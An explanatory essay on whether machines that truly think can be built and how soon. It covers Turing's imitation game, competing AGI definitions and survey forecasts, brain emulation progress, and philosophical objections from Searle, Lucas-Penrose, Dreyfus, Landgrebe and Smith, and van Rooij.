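# Will machines that truly think be built with the help of computers, and how long might it take?

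## What would count as a machine that truly thinks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The idea that it will lead to machines that truly think is older than the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* dates the birth of AI research to a Dartmouth College workshop six years later. The usual speculation is that humanity will one day build thinking machines and that computers will do part of the designing.

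The question involves three claims. The first is that nothing in principle prevents a machine from thinking, the second is that computers will do some, perhaps most, of the inventing, and the third is about how long it will take. A person can accept any of these and doubt the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. For example, a company that uses software to lay out its chips has shown that computers help with design, but not whether or when a chip could think.

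People who seem to disagree about thinking machines are often answering different questions. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, a collection of short essays from the website Edge, denied or nearly denied that such machines are possible, because she thought human thought belongs to a living body with hormones and emotions and did not believe anyone could replicate that. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in the same collection, gave a view only on timing. He thought such machines unlikely in the foreseeable future, but added that he was often wrong. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, thought human-level AI achievable and expected the remaining problems to take a generation of researchers.

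### Performance and understanding

The word "truly" is the main difficulty in defining a machine that truly thinks. Suppose a program proves a new theorem about prime numbers, and two mathematicians check the proof line by line and agree that it is correct and original. One says that the program thought of the proof, and the other says that it shuffled symbols and has no idea what a number is. Examining the proof further can't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about everything in it.

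The mathematicians' disagreement involves two senses of "thinking". In the behavioural sense, it means doing what a thinking person can do, judged by performance alone. The inner sense also requires real understanding and, on some views, consciousness. Both mathematicians agree that the program thinks in the behavioural sense, at least for this kind of work. They disagree about whether it thinks in the inner sense, and a hundred more proofs would not settle that.

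The inner sense is rather vague. Some people would accept a program that grasped what its symbols stand for, even if it felt nothing, while others think feeling is essential. The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo argued in the Edge collection that thought and emotion are a single process in people, and that computers' information processing resembles only part of it. They concluded that computers do think, but in a categorically different way. The philosopher John Searle and others have gone further, arguing that running a program can never by itself produce understanding.

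Researchers who study timing mostly avoid the question of what counts as true thinking. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, including proving publishable theorems. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to. A system that proved such theorems would qualify whether or not it understood them in any further sense.

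### Turing's substitute question

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Typing hides voice and appearance, and the interrogator may ask about anything from poetry to chess. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an interrogator would still identify a machine at that level in most rounds.

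Passing Turing's imitation game is supposed to be strong evidence that a machine thinks, though failing it is supposed to show little. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that the game would be unfair to such a machine. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine can be built to play the game well.

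Professor Jefferson raised the objection that bears on the inner sense. He said in a 1949 lecture that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the extreme version of this view, the only way to know that a *man* thinks is to be that man. People avoid this problem by the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners already use oral examinations to tell understanding from parroting. An examiner could ask the sonnet-writer why "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", and see whether it can defend its answer (it wouldn't scan) when questioned further. Examiners could likewise ask the theorem-prover which assumption the proof depends on, and what fails without it.

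This is a good reply to anyone who suspects a recording or a set of tricks. It is weaker against someone who accepts every answer in the oral examination and still doubts that the machine experiences anything. People extend the polite convention to each other partly because they have the same kind of brain, which a computer lacks. Turing thought there were mysteries about consciousness, but that his question could be answered without solving them. So the test is a proposal to ask a different question, and a reader who cares mainly about the inner sense can decline it.

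### What forecasters mean by AGI

Forecasters need an event they can put a date on, so they use the behavioural sense of thinking. They usually call the event artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary a great deal.

Two definitions come from the surveys that Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Another comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Two more come from questions on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The easier question, originally Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, is now called "weakly general AI".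 The harder one is about the "first general AI system", and its terms appear in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* and in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the question. The last definition is Shane Legg's "minimal AGI", described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

| Definition | What a machine must do | Physical skill | Cost limit |
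| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence, HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided, accomplish every task better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its economically useful non-physical tasks; be commercially available | No | At most 5 times the cost of equivalent human labour |
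| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | As one unified system: pass a Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type; score 90% on a test of common-sense reading; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics; learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | No | None |
| First general AI system (Longterm Wiki, Manifold) | As one unified system: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assemble a complicated model car; average 90% on a broad set of exam questions; score 90% on a programming test | Yes | None |
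| Minimal AGI (Legg, in The Decoder) | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | No | None |

The researchers in the survey put even odds on HLMI and full automation of labour at dates about 70 years apart, even though the two are nearly the same event as defined, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Both definitions exclude work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, not what is adopted. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. The gap may be an effect of how they asked the questions, which is a reason to be careful with any single date.

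The table gives the two-part definition that the Forecasting Research Institute states with its results. A footnote to the same article describes the event as a commercial system outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

Suppose a system is on sale that works only through a screen. In every desk occupation, from accountancy to law to programming, it beats nine professionals in ten on nearly all of their tasks, but it costs three times as much as they do. It would be AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It would not be HLMI, because it can't mend a roof and costs more than a person. It would also not be the first general AI system of the Metaculus question, because it can't assemble the model car. It could even fail to qualify as "weakly general AI", because Metaculus allows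 fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. If the developer had included twenty, the system would be disqualified however good its mathematics.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the harder Metaculus definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and also too lax, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific insight. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

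Legg's definition looks like the vaguest of the six, though he has also proposed a way to test for it. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he meant a machine able to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", possibly more. The Decoder reports that under his test, the system would first have to pass a suite of all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people would then search for weak points for months, with full access to its workings, and the system would qualify if they found none. Legg reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis sets a similarly high bar with his "Einstein test", which almost every human would fail. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), the test is to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity unaided.

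Real arguments depend on how such definitions are worded. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reports that the commentator Dean Ball claimed Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, met that definition, and that many people who worry about AI risk disagreed. Both sides can defend their view because "most", "outperform" and "highly autonomous" are open to interpretation.

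### How much of the designing computers do

The claim that computers will help design thinking machines ranges from trivially true to startling, depending on what is left for people to do. For example, a team might want a faster chip for AI.

An engineer who uses drawing and simulation tools still makes every design choice. The software draws the engineer's idea, then calculates how hot the chip will run.

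In automated design search, an engineer specifies which designs are allowed and what score to maximise, and a program generates many candidates, tests each one and keeps the best. The winning design may surprise everybody, but people still chose the goal and the range of options.

In AI-assisted research, people choose the direction and AI systems do part of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. The AI systems are no longer limited to helping with one well-defined search.

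In autonomous research, AI systems also pick the questions and judge the results, with little or no human work. If they are researching AI, they are designing their own successors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this mechanism in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, because some experts believe it will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

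The border between AI-assisted and autonomous research is the hard one to draw. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast of AI progress, defines a milestone near it called an "Automated Coder", an AI such that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition is neat because it depends on what a company would give up, not on anyone's opinion of the code. But people could still be deciding what to research at that point, so an Automated Coder only just falls within AI-assisted research. Turing had already written that a machine might help make up its own programs, and he expected this in the near future.

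### How developers build and measure a modern system

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, and training sets their values. For a language model, the training program shows the network some text with the next word hidden and compares the network's guess with the real word. It then makes the small change to each parameter that would have improved the guess, and repeats this over trillions of words. Developers usually add a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to answers that people, or an automatic checker, marked as good. Nobody writes down rules for grammar or algebra. Turing wanted to allow for something like this, where a machine works but its builders cannot satisfactorily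 describe how, because their methods were largely experimental.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

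A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models. The exam questions in the Metaculus definitions are benchmarks. If the questions, or close copies, were in the training data, a model may score well from memory. The limit on SAT exams is meant to guard against this. A benchmark also stops being informative once every strong model gets nearly everything right.

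A median forecast of 2050 does not mean that the forecaster expects the event in 2050. It means the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. The spread around the median matters as much as the median does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results for AGI, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those years also carry a condition, which is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall probability by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and even odds come some years later. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers need not multiply neatly.)

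Grace and colleagues calculated the AI Impacts dates from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each researcher. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Some of the curves rise within a few years and others hardly move for decades, so the average may match the views of only a few researchers.

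## Is there any reason in principle why a machine could not think?

Arguing about dates only makes sense if thinking machines are possible. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), gives two arguments that they are. He numbered the premises, so an opponent has to say which one is false. Both arguments conclude that there will be AI, defined as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers stipulated that only behaviour counts towards intelligence, so the arguments are about thinking in the behavioural sense.

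### Copying the brain

The emulation argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of a heart appear to. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war.

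The third premise is close to true by definition if thinking is judged only by behaviour. Whether a machine could think in principle depends mostly on the first premise and on a claim Chalmers used to support the second, that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. If the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can simulate them, then nothing about the brain prevents a computer from simulating it. The rest of the second premise, that people will manage to do this, is a claim about engineering.

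A simulated brain would probably drift away from the original, because small errors tend to grow in a system this complicated. It might order tea where the original ordered coffee. The argument only requires the simulation to keep behaving like a person, not to keep matching the original.

Denying the first premise requires a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical affects neurons and no artificial process could do the same. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this one. He did not consider the matter entirely settled, given how little anyone knows about the brain.

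Arikha objects that human thought belongs to a living body with hormones and emotions. But hormones are physical too. If she is right, an emulation has to include much of the body, which is a bigger job but not an impossible one.

### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" more strictly than Chalmers did. In the report, a simulation matches the brain's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, will most likely invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it was missing.

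Emulating a brain takes a wiring diagram, called a connectome, plus recordings of the neurons at work and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe roughly this state of affairs in 2025:

| Animal | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded at once | Best models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete | About 50% of the nervous system | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
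| Fruit fly | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Predict neural responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Circuits of the cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
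| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients | Feasibility runs near full scale, with simplified neurons |

Brain recording is more limited than the recording column suggests, because most whole-brain recordings are too slow to catch individual nerve impulses and last only minutes or hours.

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes newer methods that could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the same job to cost billions of dollars and take up to 17 years. The newer estimate is equivalent to under $1.50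 per neuron, or a little over $120 billion for a human brain. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price, and human neurons would probably cost more to map because they are long and tangled.

However, a map of how neurons connect is not enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring what neurons do from their connections as an unsolved problem, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation can leave out.

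A dispute about a virtual fly in March 2026 shows how easily people can misjudge progress here. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of the fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. Its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and passes the result to controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly. The brain model in effect supplies a command such as "forward" or "left", and the controllers work out how to move the legs.

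The forum post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord for that work, none of which Eon's system simulates. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body, and after training, the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that other neuroscientists suspect a randomly wired network might work just as well. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy". Eon's post had already listed most of the limitations, including the lack of learning, hormones and hunger.

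Bigger projects have the same difficulty. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. The team built it from databases of cell types and connections because no complete map of a mouse's cortex exists. In November 2026 Stanford announced a model of the human brain that scientists will train on data they plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes that it is an open question whether the model is useful or even feasible.

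The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Yet no model of it, or of any other animal, scores highly on all ten dimensions in Zanichelli and colleagues' ratings. This is evidence against a human emulation soon, but much weaker evidence that one is impossible in principle, because researchers mostly lack measurements and computer memory. None of the obstacles in the 2025 report is a process that computers have proved unable to follow.

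### What evolution managed without a designer

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can do it too, before long. Evolution worked without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be much faster. He concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it. The argument doesn't require anyone to understand or copy a brain.

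The argument depends almost entirely on the "if" premise. It fails if intelligence needed an enormously complicated history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is harder to rule out than it seems, because even if intelligence evolved on only one in a billion billion suitable planets, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. We can therefore learn very little about how hard it was from the fact that it happened here. Repeating the search might take far more computing than anyone will ever have.

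This weakens the argument more as a guide to when machines might think than as an argument about whether they could, because an event that has happened once is possible, however unlikely it was. But evolution built living tissue, so extending the argument to computers requires the further claim that something else can do the relevant part of what tissue does. The evolution argument therefore depends on the emulation argument more than Chalmers's presentation suggests.

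Neither argument shows which route engineers will take. Chalmers also listed machine learning as a possible route, and developers now use it to build their most capable systems.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, is aimed only at the inner sense of thinking. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rule book. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and pushes back other shapes, which the people outside read as fluent answers, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position as the man, and that a better rule book wouldn't produce understanding.

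Many philosophers reply that the man is only one component, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that there would then be two minds in one head, and that the English-speaking one can't tell us whether the other understands Chinese. People's intuitions differ sharply here, and the thought experiment can't do much to settle the disagreement.

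Chalmers thinks that a system that duplicates a brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also duplicate its understanding and consciousness. Elsewhere he supports this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If the finished system has no experience, either experience vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded away while the person sincerely reported that everything was fine. Chalmers finds both implausible. A follower of Searle can accept one of them, but must then admit that people could be badly wrong about their own minds.

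Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine that does. But he claimed that running a program is never enough, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, and that a thinking machine would also need whatever causal powers the brain has. Even if he is right, a computer could still prove every theorem and do every job in the forecasters' definitions.

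### Gödel's theorem

The Lucas-Penrose argument is also about limits on machines' performance. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. For any such system F that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which means G is true.

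The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any theorem-proving machine corresponds to a formal system F. If F is consistent, there is a true statement G that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and so cannot be that machine or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in the 1990s and concluded that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

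The flaw is in the claim that the mathematician "can see that G is true". She can prove only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go further than a machine that might be a copy of herself, she would have to know that her own mathematical reasoning never contradicts itself, and human mathematicians have no such assurance. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them as the second volume of Frege's work was going to press. Turing had made a similar reply by 1950, saying that people had asserted, but not proved, that the human intellect is free of such limits.

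Chalmers's reply works even if Penrose is right. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, but one that relies on unusual physics. Engineers could then, in principle, build a device that relies on the same physics. That device would be a machine that thinks, though not a computer in the ordinary sense. But if thinking requires such physics, progress with ordinary computers would no longer count for much, and every current AI system runs on them.

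### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI of his time, which programmers tried to build from explicit rules. He rejected the idea that intelligence consists in following such rules. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule. She would struggle to state one, and Dreyfus thought there was often no rule to state. He argued that expertise comes from having a body, being in a situation and practicing a great deal.

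Dreyfus's argument has held up well as a criticism of rule-writing. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does. Such a network also has skills that nobody wrote down as rules. The argument is therefore a reason for engineers to avoid one method, but it does not show that a thinking machine is impossible.

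### Systems that nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broader claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They defend it against critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. This system keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially, so no program will reproduce what these systems do.

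The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Across many gamblers, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, so the average across gamblers is a bad basis for advising her.

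Machine learning relies on a similar assumption about the future. A low average error on past cases guarantees a low error on new ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that past and new cases in human affairs never do, so good results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

That seems right, but the absence of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People also learn from a limited past, and nobody can guarantee how they will cope with the future. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to such processes without preparation. So at least one physical system, the brain, can do this, and it does so without a mathematical model of the world that anyone could write down.

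Their critics make two theoretical replies. One is a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the theorem doesn't tell anyone whether training will find the right network. The other reply is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer (a quantum one, in the strict version) can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. They have three answers to that:

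- The principle is a conjecture and not a theorem.
- Using it would take the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus their surroundings, and nobody could ever measure all that.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events. It would not predict an open environment.

The third answer undermines their case. A person is also only one course of events and can't predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a person would respond to a new situation as that person would, which meets their own definition of intelligence.

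Landgrebe and Smith also grant that simulating the brain might be possible in principle, but they deny that anyone will ever obtain the model. Their phrase "mathematically impossible" is therefore rather misleading, since their real target is Chalmers's second premise. Their argument is convincing against copying a brain particle by particle. It is less convincing against emulating neurons, because nobody knows how much detail matters, and against training, because the developers don't need a theory of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a language model is itself a huge implicit model and captures only regular things such as syntax, but people can test how much it captures.

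Landgrebe and Smith also discuss the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When a harder replacement that includes non-public code was released in 2025, leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the old benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith add that broken tests don't prove their thesis. They also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training, but a score of 23% on such a test is some evidence against so strong a prediction.

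In the second edition of their book, they claim that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. This resembles Dreyfus's point but goes further than his argument supports. A camera can record a cabinet-maker's hands even if she can't put her skill into words.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish.

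Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, works under very generous conditions. She can draw samples that pair a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a new situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that would count as human-like in s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one of these. The margin ε(n) can be tiny and can shrink as n, the size of the situations, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. The theorem is that no efficient method can do this, even if she is allowed to fail some of the time.

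The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies labelled samples and promises that either a short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and check whether the result predicts the labels noticeably better than chance. But under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, Perfect-vs-Chance has none either, so no such learning method exists.

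Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. Their reduction works only if the learning method can handle whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, so the theorem is about a method that learns from *any* distribution a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists already knew something very close to that.

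Guerzhoy illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof works if "ImageNet labels" replaces "human behaviour" throughout. It would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it over a decade ago. It would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The proof might be repaired if people could carry out any algorithm, because human behaviour would then include the hard cases too. For instance, a person might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so small. When they use pen and paper, the written steps could go into the training data, which may make the learning easier. He also calls the secret-key case unnatural,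 and it does seem to be the wrong test, because a machine that could encrypt its own messages would be human-like enough.

None of this shows that a machine can learn human-like behaviour, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Nobody has a mathematical description of how people behave, so nobody can prove much about whether that behaviour can be learned. Even if the proof were repaired, it wouldn't apply to brain emulation, which works from a map of the brain rather than from samples of behaviour.

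### From possible to built

Even if thinking machines are possible, people may never build them. Chalmers allowed for this with the phrase "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents it, and divided the defeaters into unfavourable circumstances and lack of motivation. For thinking machines to be built, people must keep trying for as long as it takes, and must be able to find a method that works and is cheap enough that somebody will pay for it. There must also be no catastrophe that ends technological progress first, and no permanent ban on the research.

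To illustrate how much these conditions matter, take some invented numbers. Suppose that in every year of trying, people have a 1% chance of succeeding and a 0.25% chance of being permanently stopped. The chance that they ever succeed is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. Now suppose that nothing ever stops them, but that the 1% halves every ten years because money and good ideas run out. The chance that they ever succeed drops to about 14%. So even if a thinking machine is possible and people have forever to build it, it may never be built if the yearly chance of success falls too quickly.

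Chalmers thought that motivation was the most likely obstacle on the path from human-level AI to machines far beyond it. People might decline to build such systems, or governments might prevent them. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build them first. A ban that covered only some countries, or lasted only twenty years, would change when thinking machines were built and perhaps who built them. To prevent them permanently, a ban would have to cover everyone capable of building one and never be repealed.

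## Can computers find designs that people could not work out for themselves?

People have long disagreed about how to find a method for building a thinking machine. One view is that they must first understand thinking. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, thought people would have to understand the brain better before they could build a machine cleverer than themselves. The other view is that people can set up a search that tries many designs and keeps whatever works, even if nobody can explain why it works, much as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

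If Good is right, the date of the first thinking machine depends on progress in understanding the brain, which has been slow. If a search can find the design instead, the date depends more on how large and how good a search people can run.

### The child machine

Turing guessed that a program would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker way, which led him to the idea of a search.

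Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

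This is fairly close to how developers now work. The code that defines and trains a small language model can fit in several hundred lines, while training sets millions or billions of parameters. But people mostly design the untrained model (the "child") by hand, and only its training (the "education") is automatic.

Turing also noticed a problem with teaching by reward and punishment alone. A pupil who hears only "yes" or "no" gets at most one bit of information from each answer. To learn a poem this way, a child would have to guess it and be hit for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, such as a language for giving instructions. A program that searches for designs has the same problem if it receives only a score.

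### Drexler's automated engineering

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with human minds and leads towards machines that could pass Turing's test. Work on technical AI leads towards automated engineering, in which a person states what a device should do and a machine proposes, tests and improves designs. Drexler thought of design as variation and selection, much like evolution, so he saw no need for the machine to resemble a person. He expected automated engineering to speed up the development of technology generally, including the computers that AI runs on.

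Language came before design, or at least at the same time, whereas his view implied that computers could do much of the designing long before any of them could hold a conversation. The most flexible design programs of 2025 and 2026 are built around language models, which learned from human writing.

### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. If that is true of all computers, they can't find designs that their programmers couldn't have found.

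Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that a critic would put the surprise down to his own mind. His better reply was that someone who knows a fact doesn't automatically know everything that follows from it, though people tend to assume so. For example, someone can know all the rules of chess and still not know the best first move. Turing also said that the teacher of a learning machine will often have little idea what is going on inside it.

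The phrase "what we know how to order" in Lovelace's objection is ambiguous. An engineer can order a program to find the shortest wiring for a chip without knowing what that wiring looks like. Her objection therefore doesn't limit which designs a computer can find. The engineer still gave the order and decided that a good chip has short wiring.

### How automated design search works

Once people have chosen which designs are allowed and how to score them, the program makes new candidates, usually by changing old ones. It scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats the process with those.

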